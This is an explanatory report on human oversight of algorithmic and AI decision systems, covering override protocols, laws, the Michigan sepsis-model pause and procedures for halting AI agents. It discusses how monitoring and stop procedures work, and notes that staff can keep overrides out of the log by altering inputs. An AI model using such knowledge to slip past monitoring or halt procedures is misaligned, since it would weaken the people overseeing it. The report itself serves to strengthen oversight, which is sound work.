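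California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects a narrower group. It covers employees of the companies that develop these models, and only those who assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not protect a claims handler who reports a faulty fraud score, even if her employer's software uses one of these models.

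### When a person really makes the decision

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system is high-risk in the EU, but it can take a system outside California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, so California's definition of a reviewer matters. The state's privacy regulator wrote the regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Businesses must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

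A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The German loan officers would have failed this test because they lacked that authority. A manager who can reverse any rejection but upholds every one without opening the files would also fail, because she doesn't analyse anything. Participants in Chan's experiment who chose not to see why the AI had rated a borrower as risky might have failed too, if the explanation counted as relevant information.

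A business that relies on human review to stay outside the regulations may need evidence of what its reviewers do, especially if they never change a decision. Notes on difficult cases, including those where reviewers agreed with the system, would help.

One exception to the opt-out also depends on human authority. It applies when a business lets customers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. That could help a customer whose loan officer can't change the decision, but the customer has to start the appeal, as older people do in Australia's review process.

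California's SB 1120, a 2024 law, allows health insurers to use algorithms when they review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another suitably qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The professional must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and the algorithm may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients.

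These requirements address some of the former employees' complaints about NaviHealth. But NaviHealth already had physicians making the final decisions, and its staff doubted that one of them read the files properly. Even if a law requires doctors to consider each file, an insurer that rejects 200 requests a day needs to give them enough time to do it. State law would also have had little effect on the patients in the NaviHealth case, because federal rules largely displace it for private Medicare plans.

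California's legislators have also tried to extend this approach to dismissal. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. Legislators introduced a new bill on the subject, SB 947, in 2026. Any rule against relying "solely" on AI is hard to apply when a supervisor signs a list of people to dismiss that the system gave her. She is involved, but if she knows nothing about the workers and has no practical way to remove a name, the system is still effectively making the decision.

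### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found two connected problems. First, people are mostly unable to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the policies expect them to do. Second, he argues, human review can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate without making it safe, because a government can answer criticism by pointing to the official who reviews the output. It can also shift the blame to that official from those who chose the algorithm.

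Good evidence supports the first claim in some settings. Most bail judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm, and staff at Michigan's unemployment agency let many wrong fraud findings through. But Allegheny County's screeners noticed some faulty scores, and the car-parts buyers were right about new products. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it claims there is no evidence that oversight works. The results depend on the task and what the person knows.

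Green's second claim is harder to test because it concerns what would have happened without the oversight rule. A government might have abandoned the algorithm, or used it with nobody checking. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who similarly warns that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

One reply is that the law can require overseers to have authority and training, not just to be present, and can require the organisation to record what they do. Existing laws contain all of these requirements, but the table shows that they are scattered across different laws.

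| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Platform Work Directive | California's test of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | Yes | Yes, for staff whom the bank names | Yes | Yes |
| Training or knowledge | Yes | Not in this article | Yes | Yes |
| Record of each override | Automatic logs only | Yes | Not specifically | No |
| Check on how overrides turn out | Not specifically | Yes | Not specifically | No |
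| Protection for overseers who override | No | No | Yes | No |

Checking how overrides turn out is the best answer to Green's criticism, because it could show that the overseers aren't catching errors. Authority and training can't show this, since a well-trained person with full authority may still make worse decisions than the algorithm. Of the four, only the banking rule clearly requires the check, and it applies to decisions whose results a bank can often observe. An agency that denies people home care or detains them would find the check much harder to carry out.

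Under the AI Act, a provider can't legally sell an inaccurate high-risk system on the ground that somebody will correct its errors. Article 14 describes human oversight as a safeguard against risks that may remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include standards for data and accuracy. In practice, though, a regulator may find it easier to confirm that a deployer has appointed an overseer than to establish that the system is accurate enough.

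Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. Under that rule, Australia's health department would have had to test its aged care algorithm with assessors before the launch, both with the override and without it. Such a trial would take time and money, and might delay a useful tool. But it would also have shown how often assessors are right when they disagree with the algorithm, which is the evidence missing from the argument over restoring the override.

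## What does a written override protocol contain?

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority but lets each deployer decide which employees may change which results. An override protocol records those decisions. Allegheny County has published such rules for its child-welfare risk score, and Spain's Interior Ministry has published them for VioGén, which rates the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner.

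### Decisions and defaults

A protocol must identify the decisions it covers and what happens to each one if nobody intervenes. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny Family Screening Tool covers only reports that the county may decline to investigate. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received in 2017. Pennsylvania requires an immediate investigation of allegations that meet certain legal criteria, whatever the score, so staff can't override those investigations. In April 2017, about 10% of reports had no score because the county knew too little about the family, and staff decided those cases as they had before the tool existed.

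The county sets a default decision for the highest and lowest scores, and that decision stands unless a supervisor changes it. A research summary by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) shows that the thresholds have changed.

| Default | Rule in April 2019 | Rule in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Score of 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16 | The same |
| Don't investigate | Score of 1 to 10 and every child at least 12 | Score of 1 to 12 and every child at least 7 |
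| None | All other scored reports | All other scored reports |

A supervisor's decision to investigate a family with a score of 12 and one child, aged eight, would have been ordinary in 2019 but an override by 2024. Override rates from before and after the change therefore can't be compared fairly.

Until November 2018, the first version of the tool had only the high-risk default, which the county labelled "mandatory". Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated 61% of these reports, so supervisors overrode the default in 39% of cases. The county's 2024 summary cites an earlier study that put the override rate at about a quarter. The two figures may cover different periods or be based on different ways of counting reports.

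The county thought its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", but a later evaluation found a larger change. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children from the 17 months after the second version's full launch with about 31,000 from before the county had any tool. The probability of an investigation rose by about two percentage points overall, almost entirely because it rose substantially among high-risk cases. The researchers could not fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other policy changes and the pandemic.

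### Grounds for an override

Allegheny's supervisors may refuse a high-risk default whenever they think an investigation is unnecessary, but they must justify the refusal in writing. Spain's rule was narrower. The Interior Ministry's *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020) allowed police officers to correct VioGén's automatic rating when they had information that supported the change.

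*Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, a help page for staff using Ohio's child-welfare record system (SACWIS), describes how caseworkers override a calculated risk score, not a machine-learning output. A caseworker selects a reason from a list and then explains it in her own words. The page also refers to "mandatory" overrides, which suggests that caseworkers must change the risk level in some circumstances, whatever the score.

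Broad discretion lets a supervisor respond to something nobody foresaw, but it also lets her act on a hunch. A protocol can instead require staff to have information the software lacks. This fits the evidence on when overrides help, since the car-parts buyers and Colorado's social workers did well when they had such information. A lender might let a loan officer override a rejection if she has evidence that the system has the wrong income for the applicant, but not just because he seemed reliable.

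That rule would exclude a loan officer who has noticed that the model keeps rejecting seasonal workers with good repayment records but has no new fact about the current applicant. She needs permission to escalate the case because the model itself may be faulty. A list of reasons should include that one, or staff will choose "other", as doctors had to when they thought the kidney alert was wrong.

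### Who may act alone

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their 2026 oversight framework with an example from air traffic control, though it isn't a real control room's manual. AI systems predict aircraft paths, warn of conflicts and recommend solutions. The controller, who may have only moments to decide what to do with a recommendation, has six options. The second column of the table adds an invented case in which the AI recommends that an aircraft climb.

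| Option | What the controller might do |
|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | Tell the pilot to climb |
| Override it | Use her own judgement and turn the aircraft instead |
| Modify it | Tell the pilot to climb to a different height |
| Seek verification | Check with the pilot, a supervisor or ground staff |
| Disable a function | If the risk is high, switch off such recommendations for a time and work manually |
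| Escalate or log | Call technical support, or record the problem for later analysis |

Controllers can immediately override or ignore recommendations within their own sector, the area of airspace they manage. The example is less clear about who may disable a function. One passage gives that authority to both controllers and supervisors, while another leaves decisions about activating and deactivating systems to supervisors. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between the two roles as a risk. This ambiguity could leave a controller waiting for permission she doesn't need, or let her switch off a function a colleague is using. A protocol should therefore treat disabling a function separately from overriding one recommendation, and set conditions for suspending and restarting the function.

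Allegheny County has more time and involves two people in each decision. Call screeners gather information and make a recommendation, but according to the county only their supervisors make the final choice. *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a Child Welfare Monitor blog post, reports instead that a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override a high-risk default but can override a low-risk one alone. The county is the better authority on its own rules, but the arrangement in the blog post has a clear rationale. Wrongly overriding a high-risk default could leave a child in danger, while wrongly overriding a low-risk one leads to an unnecessary investigation.

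A second approval helps only if the approver can tell good overrides from harmful ones. The organisation in the earlier example had 100 wrong recommendations, 60 good overrides and 30 harmful ones, which resulted in 70 bad outcomes. If an approver blocks 20% of the good overrides and 60% of the harmful ones, 48 good and 12 harmful overrides remain, and bad outcomes fall to 64 (100 − 48 + 12). If the approver instead blocks a third of both kinds, 40 good and 20 harmful overrides remain, and bad outcomes rise to 80.

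Two people may also check less carefully than one if each expects the other to do it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that having two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility. A protocol can reduce this risk by giving each overseer a different task. For example, a loan officer could confirm the applicant's income from payslips, and her manager could check that the loan is within the bank's limits.

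### Raising and lowering a score

VioGén, a risk assessment system used by Spanish police, shows why a protocol might permit overrides in only one direction. Police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007, according to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). In the 2020 version, an officer answered questions about 35 indicators, including threats, weapons and recent jealousy. A statistical formula turned the answers into a risk level, which determined how much protection the police gave the woman whose case was assessed.

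The 2020 guide let officers correct the automatic result upwards only. A second automatic scale checked cases that the formula had placed at medium risk or below, and raised the risk level of some that showed signs of possible lethal violence. Officers later reassessed each case with another form, which took account of favourable signs such as the man keeping his distance. These rules belonged to a 2019 protocol, which the ministry replaced from 30 June 2025 when it introduced VioGén-2.

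An upward-only rule makes sense if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose giving a woman in danger too little protection is 50 times as bad as giving another woman protection she doesn't need. If *p* is the probability that a rating is too high, an officer should lower it only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 50,

which requires *p* to be greater than 50/51, or about 98%. The figure of 50 is invented, but it shows how sure an officer might have to be. A ministry could reasonably decide that officers will so seldom be that sure that it is safer not to let them lower ratings at all.

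The rule also has drawbacks. Police have limited time, so a needlessly high rating for one woman may take protection from another. An officer who is convinced a rating is too high can't record an override, but she might use a workaround, such as answering a borderline question about jealousy differently. Even if officers never do this, the record of overrides will include only cases they thought the formula rated too low. The ministry would need another way to find cases the formula rated too high.

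Allegheny lets supervisors override both high and low scores, so its records can show disagreement in either direction. Both kinds of error matter because an unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family and a missed one may leave a child at risk.

### What goes in the log

Ohio's system shows the calculated risk level beside the override, but the caseworker can't edit that level there. She records whether she is overriding it, selects a reason and writes an explanation. She can revise these entries until the assessment is approved. The screen then becomes read-only, so she can't improve her reasons after learning how the case turned out.

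Herrmann also wants employees to record why they intervened, and suggests that they could decide for themselves before they see the AI's proposal. If a lender put that first decision in its log, it could see whether the model had changed anyone's mind. An entry might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Reject; model version 4; 11 March, 10:14 |
| Employee's first view | Approve |
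| Decision | Approve a loan of £8,000 |
| Reason | Wrong information in the system |
| Evidence | Payslips show monthly income of £2,900, not £1,900 |
| Second approval | Branch manager; 11 March, 15:30 |
| Follow-up | Loan officer to correct the income record by 13 March |
| Outcome | Check repayments after 12 months |

The version number matters because a model's behaviour can change. In November 2018, Allegheny County replaced its first model with one that didn't predict repeat reports and left out most of the mental health and addiction records the first had used. A score of 18 didn't necessarily mean the same thing in both versions.

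The follow-up needs a date and a named person, since the doctors who promised to monitor risky drug combinations often didn't. If the loan officer corrects the income figure and runs the model again, the log should keep both the original recommendation and the new one. Otherwise the model and the officer will appear to have agreed all along.

A log should also let staff record doubts about a recommendation they follow. The loan officer might accept a rejection because she has no evidence against it but note that the stated reason makes no sense. If ten colleagues write the same thing, the lender has a reason to examine the model even though nobody overrode it.

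### How long an escalation may take

An escalation needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. At the insurer described earlier, software automatically rejects flagged claims after ten days. If a handler escalates a claim on day eight and the fraud investigator has five days to respond, the customer may receive a rejection before the investigator has opened the file. The escalation must stop the ten-day countdown, or the investigator must answer within two days.

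The right default for a disputed recommendation depends on how much harm a delay would do. A lender can hold a disputed application for a day. A nurse who disputes an urgent treatment needs a doctor quickly, and an air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths has to act before consulting anyone. For less urgent decisions, Herrmann's scheme includes an option in which a person can reject the AI's result and the process pauses until new information arrives or a deadline passes.

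A short deadline is useful only if reviewers have time to meet it. Suppose staff escalate eight cases a day and a manager can review six. The backlog grows by two cases a day and reaches 12, or two days' work, after six days. New cases will then miss a two-day limit. The organisation has to add another reviewer, let staff decide more cases alone or accept longer delays.

In late 2017, Allegheny County discovered that its call screeners had departed from the normal order of work. They were short-staffed and had more calls than usual, so they began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. When they ran it on the last group, sometimes a week or two later, some of the reports had high scores. The county had no system for detecting such delays, frontline managers didn't report the problem, and the county said it was lucky to notice. It gave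 the screeners extra support and began tracking how long each report waited for a score and a decision.

The screeners hadn't seen the tool's advice yet, so they weren't necessarily rejecting it. A protocol that counts only overrides would have missed this, so a protocol should also record when each person received a case and when they acted.

### Feedback to employees

Employees who escalate a case should learn what the reviewer decided and why, and those who override a recommendation should, if possible, learn how the case turned out. In 2024, Allegheny County planned to give call screeners tailored feedback on situations where their overrides could improve or weaken results. The county had not yet reported whether this helped.

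Such feedback will be incomplete because the county can't learn what an investigation would have found in a family it didn't visit (the selective-labels problem). A supervisor who hears only about children who came to harm may become too cautious, so she also needs to hear about similar families who had no later reports, though a lack of reports doesn't prove they were safe.

The county lets staff report scores that look wrong, but staff can't change them. In a survey described in its 2019 document, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The county made at least one change at the screeners' request. The model's developers had left out the current allegation because they thought screeners could judge it better, but they added it to the second version to increase staff confidence.

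The county's 2024 summary cites research by Kawakami and colleagues in which some screeners said that the county discounted their feedback. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to work out how it calculated scores. The county could have answered some of their questions by replying briefly to each report of an odd score, saying whether the data were wrong and what the county had done in response.

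### When a pattern triggers a review

If a fault gives many employees a few doubtful recommendations each, one person's feedback won't reveal it. Herrmann argues that managers should check whether people keep making the same intervention and, if so, consider changing the system. In the air-traffic example, experienced controllers look for errors that colleagues in several sectors have noticed, and developers analyse which recommendations staff accepted or rejected.

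An organisation can also set a number that automatically starts a review. Suppose a lender's model makes 400 recommendations a month and staff usually override 5% of them. The lender should expect 400 × 0.05 = 20 overrides a month. If every recommendation has the same independent chance of an override, the standard deviation, which measures how much the monthly count normally varies, is

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = √19 ≈ 4.4.

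Three standard deviations above the mean is about 33.1, so the lender would start a review when the count reached 34.

If nothing had changed, the count would reach 34 by chance in about 0.2% of months, or roughly once every 40 years. If a fault doubled the override rate to 10%, the count would reach 34 in about 86% of months, so the lender would usually detect the change in the first month. But if the rate rose only to 7%, the count would reach 34 in about 14% of months, and the lender would take seven months on average to detect the change.

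These figures are less reliable if overrides come in clusters. A change in interest rates could make staff disagree with the model about many borrowers in the same week, and the count would then vary by more than 4.4. The trigger also has to change with the workload. At 600 recommendations a month, the lender should expect 30 overrides, and the trigger would be 47.

Informal overrides can keep the number of logged overrides below the limit even when the model has a serious fault. Suppose staff disagree with 40 recommendations in a month, twice as many as usual, but in 25 cases they change the applicant's details until the model gives the result they want. The log then contains only 15 overrides, fewer than usual.

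An upper limit on the override rate won't catch a fall to zero. Suppose a lender's staff usually override 5% of 400 recommendations a month. If that rate still held, the chance of a month without overrides would be 0.95<sup>400</sup>, or about one in 800 million. The override button may have stopped working, a manager may have told staff not to use it, staff may have stopped reading the recommendations, or the model may have improved. A lower limit that triggers a review at six or fewer overrides would prompt the lender to find out. The lender should also compare each month with a fixed earlier period. If it keeps recalculating the usual rate from recent months, a slow fall from 20 overrides to none may never trigger a review.

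A total can hide a fault that affects one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 applications come from self-employed people, for whom staff usually make two overrides a month. If a fault raises that to 12, the total rises from 20 to 30, which is still below the trigger. A separate limit for the group, calculated in the same way, would start a review at seven overrides. But more limits mean more false alarms. If the lender divided its applications into ten groups of 40, chance alone would start a review about once every two and a half years.

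The trigger detects change, so it won't respond to a rate that has always been high. In Allegheny County, a 39% override rate for high-risk reports might have looked normal. The county looked into the reasons and found that many of these reports were about older children whose situations staff didn't see as abuse or neglect. The tool scored them highly because of their long history with child protection, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a greater risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county concluded that it should consider other kinds of support for them. Forcing supervisors to follow the default would have led to more investigations without necessarily giving these children the help they needed.

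Reviewers should also check the data that go into a model. Allegheny County found that changes in how it classified mental health diagnoses had altered some of its tool's inputs, and its analysts had to spot such changes manually. The county began building software to alert them when an input changed sharply. Such an alert could reveal a fault even if it hadn't led staff to override any recommendations.

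### Protecting people who override

Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organisation's practices protect or encourage that decision. He presents this as obvious and does not test it. The NaviHealth case managers who feared discipline, and the Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides, are consistent with his argument. Adam Hart refused the sepsis order without such backing, but an organisation can't rely on every employee to do the same.

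Allegheny's written rules give supervisors full discretion, and their high override rate suggests they use it. But Kawakami and colleagues found that some call screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county also wrote in 2019 that it was considering a stronger approach to get more agreement on very high and very low scores. A screener who knew that might reasonably doubt whether her managers wanted her to disagree.

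A lender's protection clause could promise not to penalise staff for an honest override within their authority, even if the borrower later defaults. The lender could still discipline someone who invented evidence or favoured a friend. It should review decisions to follow recommendations in the same way, so that agreeing with the AI isn't safer for staff than overriding it.

Productivity targets can undermine this promise. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a loan officer must finish 20 applications a day and each override takes an extra half hour, two overrides add an hour to her work. The lender should lower her target on those days so that she isn't penalized for using a power the protocol gives her.

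## When is a whole system paused, and who decides?

If a lender's override count suddenly doubles, finding the cause may take weeks, and someone has to decide whether staff should keep using the model in the meantime. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop procedure and deployers to suspend dangerous systems, but each organisation must still decide who can give the order. Many specialists don't know who has that authority, even though they might be expected to.

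### Who knows how to stop the system

ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields (ISACA, 2026). Of these, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's commentary on the poll.

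The other 49% presumably had no process or didn't test theirs regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that only 20% had a process. If that includes the 12%, another 8% had a process they didn't test regularly and 41% had none. This breakdown is uncertain because ISACA's own announcements don't give the 20% figure.

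The poll also asked how quickly the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA reports that 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Even if everyone with a regularly tested process was among the 32%, 20% of respondents expected to stop a system within an hour without one. Their estimate may be right, but they have less reason to be confident in it.

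A privacy specialist who answers "don't know" may have a colleague who could switch the system off in a minute. Several respondents may work for the same employer, so 12% of respondents isn't necessarily 12% of organisations. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it benefits if employers believe they are unprepared. The question about speed concerned security incidents, and a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong may wait longer than an engineer who has found an intruder, because fewer people will treat her report as an emergency.

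Among 681 European respondents, 59% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system and 21% said half an hour or less. ISACA suggests that most organisations could therefore leave a faulty system running for more than half an hour. That conclusion goes too far, because it counts everyone who didn't know as having said more than half an hour.

Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. In the worldwide poll, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% didn't know. The person responsible for harm need not be the one who stops the system. A board member can reasonably answer for a hospital's use of AI, but a nurse can't call one at night about a faulty alert.

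### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a whole system, the Epic Sepsis Model, after its nurses reported too many alerts. This AI tool, used in many American hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured how much the number of alerts had risen there and at hospitals in three other health systems, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

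The table gives totals for all 24 hospitals. Each system's figures are counted from the week of its first COVID-19 case. Wong and colleagues counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
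| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already started to rise, but the total number of alerts was slightly lower than before because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. A manager who watched only the total would have seen nothing unusual.

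Losing those patients can't explain the whole increase. There were 3,525 fewer patients three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would have produced the same 953 alerts a day, equal to 14% of them. The hospitals had 1,363 alerts a day. The extra 410 must have come from sicker patients, from a model that no longer worked as well, or from both.

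The second possibility is dataset shift, in which the data a model receives no longer match the data its developers used. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a fever and a fast pulse have bacterial sepsis. An epidemic then brings in another 200 patients with the same signs, only 10 of whom have bacterial sepsis. The share with sepsis falls from 30% to about 13%, but a model trained before the epidemic will still estimate each patient's chance at 30%.

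DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* says that in the Michigan case COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the hospital switched the model off because of false alerts. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not test the model's accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, which would produce more alerts even from a model that worked perfectly.

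Many false alarms would have been normal in any case. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the hospital's own account by Piatek, Wong's study colleague Karandeep Singh explains that the score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's alert went off at a score of 6. If the scores were accurate, 94 of every 100 patients who scored exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in that time.

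The nurses could not have told from the bedside whether the model had become less accurate. But Singh says they reported a rise in alerts "at levels that felt untenable", and that was enough to justify considering a pause, because staff who can't respond to every alert will miss some of the correct ones. The next step depends on the cause. An inaccurate model needs correcting, but if the model is accurate and produces too much work, the hospital may need more staff or a higher alert threshold.

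### What Michigan gave up

Pausing a system also removes its correct recommendations, so the case for a pause is stronger when the system adds little. DHInsights describes an earlier Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays, in which the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases and rarely found one that staff had not already noticed. The patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, so COVID-19 can't have caused these results, although DHInsights presents them alongside the pandemic.

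Based on those figures, the hospital probably lost few early warnings when it paused the alerts. Its managers may not have known this in April 2020, because the study came out in 2021. But Wong and colleagues note that sepsis warning systems in general had not reliably improved patients' health, which is a reason to worry less about pausing one for a few weeks. A hospital would need much stronger evidence before pausing a tool that regularly caught illnesses its doctors missed.

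Neither Wong and colleagues nor Piatek describes a replacement for the alerts. Nurses and doctors presumably relied on their own observations, as they already did for the many cases the model missed. Neither account reports what happened to patients during the pause, so we can't tell whether the hospital detected sepsis sooner or later without the model.

The hospital also had options short of a full pause. It could have raised the alert threshold from 6 to, say, 10, which would have produced fewer alerts but missed some patients with lower scores. It could have shown alerts only on wards with few COVID-19 patients. Or it could have kept the alerts and suspended the usual response to them. Wong and colleagues warn that many hospitals designed that response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit a patient with COVID-19 even if the alert is correct. Adam Hart objected to the fluids in Nevada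 on similar grounds.

These narrower measures keep more of the system's benefits, but someone has to work out which one fits the fault. That takes time, and in April 2020 the people who could do it were busy. A hospital can instead pause the whole system first and restore the useful parts later.

### Nurses report and a committee decides

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that the clinicians who use AI are generally the ones responsible for noticing and reporting its problems. After Michigan's nurses noticed and reported problems with the model, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee deactivated it, according to DHInsights.

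The committee could compare wards, which no single nurse could do, but it depended on nurses to report that something was wrong. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a committee with expertise in both the AI system and how staff will use it, and to monitor the system continuously with its developers.

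Much of the published account comes from people close to the decision. Singh worked on both the study of alert numbers and the letter, and Piatek describes him as head of the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee. The account may still be accurate, but nobody from outside appears to have examined whether the hospital acted at the right time.

Approving a tool and pausing one call for different procedures, as the committee's current rules illustrate. Michigan Medicine says the committee meets monthly for an hour and a half. It can endorse an AI tool only if at least six of nine voting departments are represented and every voting member present agrees. This caution makes sense for adoption, since a hospital can usually wait a month for a new tool.

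The same rule would work poorly in emergencies. Suppose nine members vote on a pause that is necessary, and each has an independent 90% chance of recognising this. The chance that all nine agree is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 39%. A single doubtful member would keep a dangerous tool running, and a report made the day after a meeting could wait a month for a vote.

A hospital could instead let any one of the nine order a pause. If each has a 2% chance of ordering an unnecessary pause in a given month, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%, which is roughly one unnecessary pause every six months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the system helps and how long the pause lasts. If the committee reviews each pause within a day, a mistaken one leaves patients without alerts for at most a day.

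This suggests making a pause easy to start and harder to end. One trained person on each shift could have authority to suspend a tool immediately, while only the committee could restore it. That person would also need protection if the pause proved unnecessary, or she might wait for someone else to take the risk.

Wong and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan, although alerts rose across the group as a whole. The increase was uneven, with larger hospitals generally seeing alerts for a bigger share of their patients and smaller hospitals varying more. If the developer had switched the model off everywhere, hospitals where it was still manageable would have lost it. But if each hospital decides alone, each must discover the problem for itself, so a hospital that pauses a tool should tell the developer and the tool's other users why.

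### When the system acts by itself

A sepsis alert doesn't lead to treatment until a nurse acts on it, but an AI agent may already have acted by the time someone notices a mistake. Stopping the agent then only prevents further actions.

In ISACA's worldwide poll, 36% of respondents said that people in their organisation approved most AI-generated actions before the system carried them out. Another 26% said people reviewed selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said people intervened only when something alerted them to a possible problem, and 20% didn't know. So at least 37% worked in organisations where people usually saw an action only after it had happened, or never saw it.

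*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% identified a gap in approval and control. Neither survey measured how often an agent did something harmful or how often a person stopped one in time.

The damage an agent can do before it stops depends on more than the off switch. If it takes *r* actions an hour, the number it completes after a fault begins is

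*N* = *r* × (*D* + *A* + *H*)

where *D* is the time until someone detects the fault, *A* is the time needed to find a person with authority to stop the agent, and *H* is the time the halt itself takes, all in hours.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides claims and sends 60 letters an hour. A fault begins at 9 a.m., and a claims handler notices it at 1 p.m. She needs an hour to find someone with the authority to stop the agent, and the technical team needs another half hour to stop it. The agent sends 60 × (4 + 1 + 0.5) = 330 letters after the fault begins. The table shows what the insurer would gain by improving each stage separately.

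| Change | Letters sent before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| Technical team halts it in 5 minutes instead of 30 | 305 |
| Handler may stop it herself, with no wait for permission | 270 |
| Handler notices after 1 hour instead of 4 | 150 |

These numbers are invented, and not every letter would be wrong. But they show why ISACA's question about how long a halt takes covers only part of the problem, since an organisation that can stop its agent in five minutes may still be slow to discover that it should.

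Requiring approval before each action would remove much of this delay, but a handler who approves 60 letters an hour has only a minute for each and may soon be clicking without reading. If only ten of the letters reject a claim, the insurer could have her approve those and let the agent send the rest. She would then have six minutes for each rejection. Some wrong payments would go out, but the insurer may be able to recover them more easily than it can repair the harm to a customer who has gone without a kitchen.

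A delay can also give people time to intervene. If the insurer holds every letter for two hours before sending it, the handler who stops the agent after five and a half hours can still cancel the last 120 letters. Only 210 reach customers. Customers with honest claims wait two hours longer, which few will notice. The same delay would make an agent useless for work such as blocking a stolen bank card.

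Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause new problems. Suppose the insurer's agent pays a claim and then marks it as paid. If someone stops it between the two steps, the claim will look unpaid, and a handler may pay it again. The person who orders the pause needs a list of what the agent has finished, what it has started and what it was about to do. She also needs to know whether the pause covers tasks the agent has already scheduled or passed to other software. Otherwise the agent could still send a letter the next morning, when everyone believes it is off.

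### Working without it

Once a system has stopped, somebody has to do its work. According to ISACA's commentary, an organisation in a real incident needs fallback options, as well as clear ownership, escalation paths, decision authority and tested procedures.

When a system that only makes recommendations is paused, the fallback may be simple, because staff already make the final decisions. A claims handler without the model's fraud score can still read the file. She may work more slowly and miss frauds the model would have caught, so the insurer could ask for a second opinion on large claims until the model is running again.

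An older method can serve as a fallback if it doesn't share the AI model's fault. Before hospitals had AI sepsis models, they used simple rules based on signs of inflammation. A hospital that pauses its model could return to those rules, but some of them use body temperature, so COVID-19 would have caused false alarms with them too.

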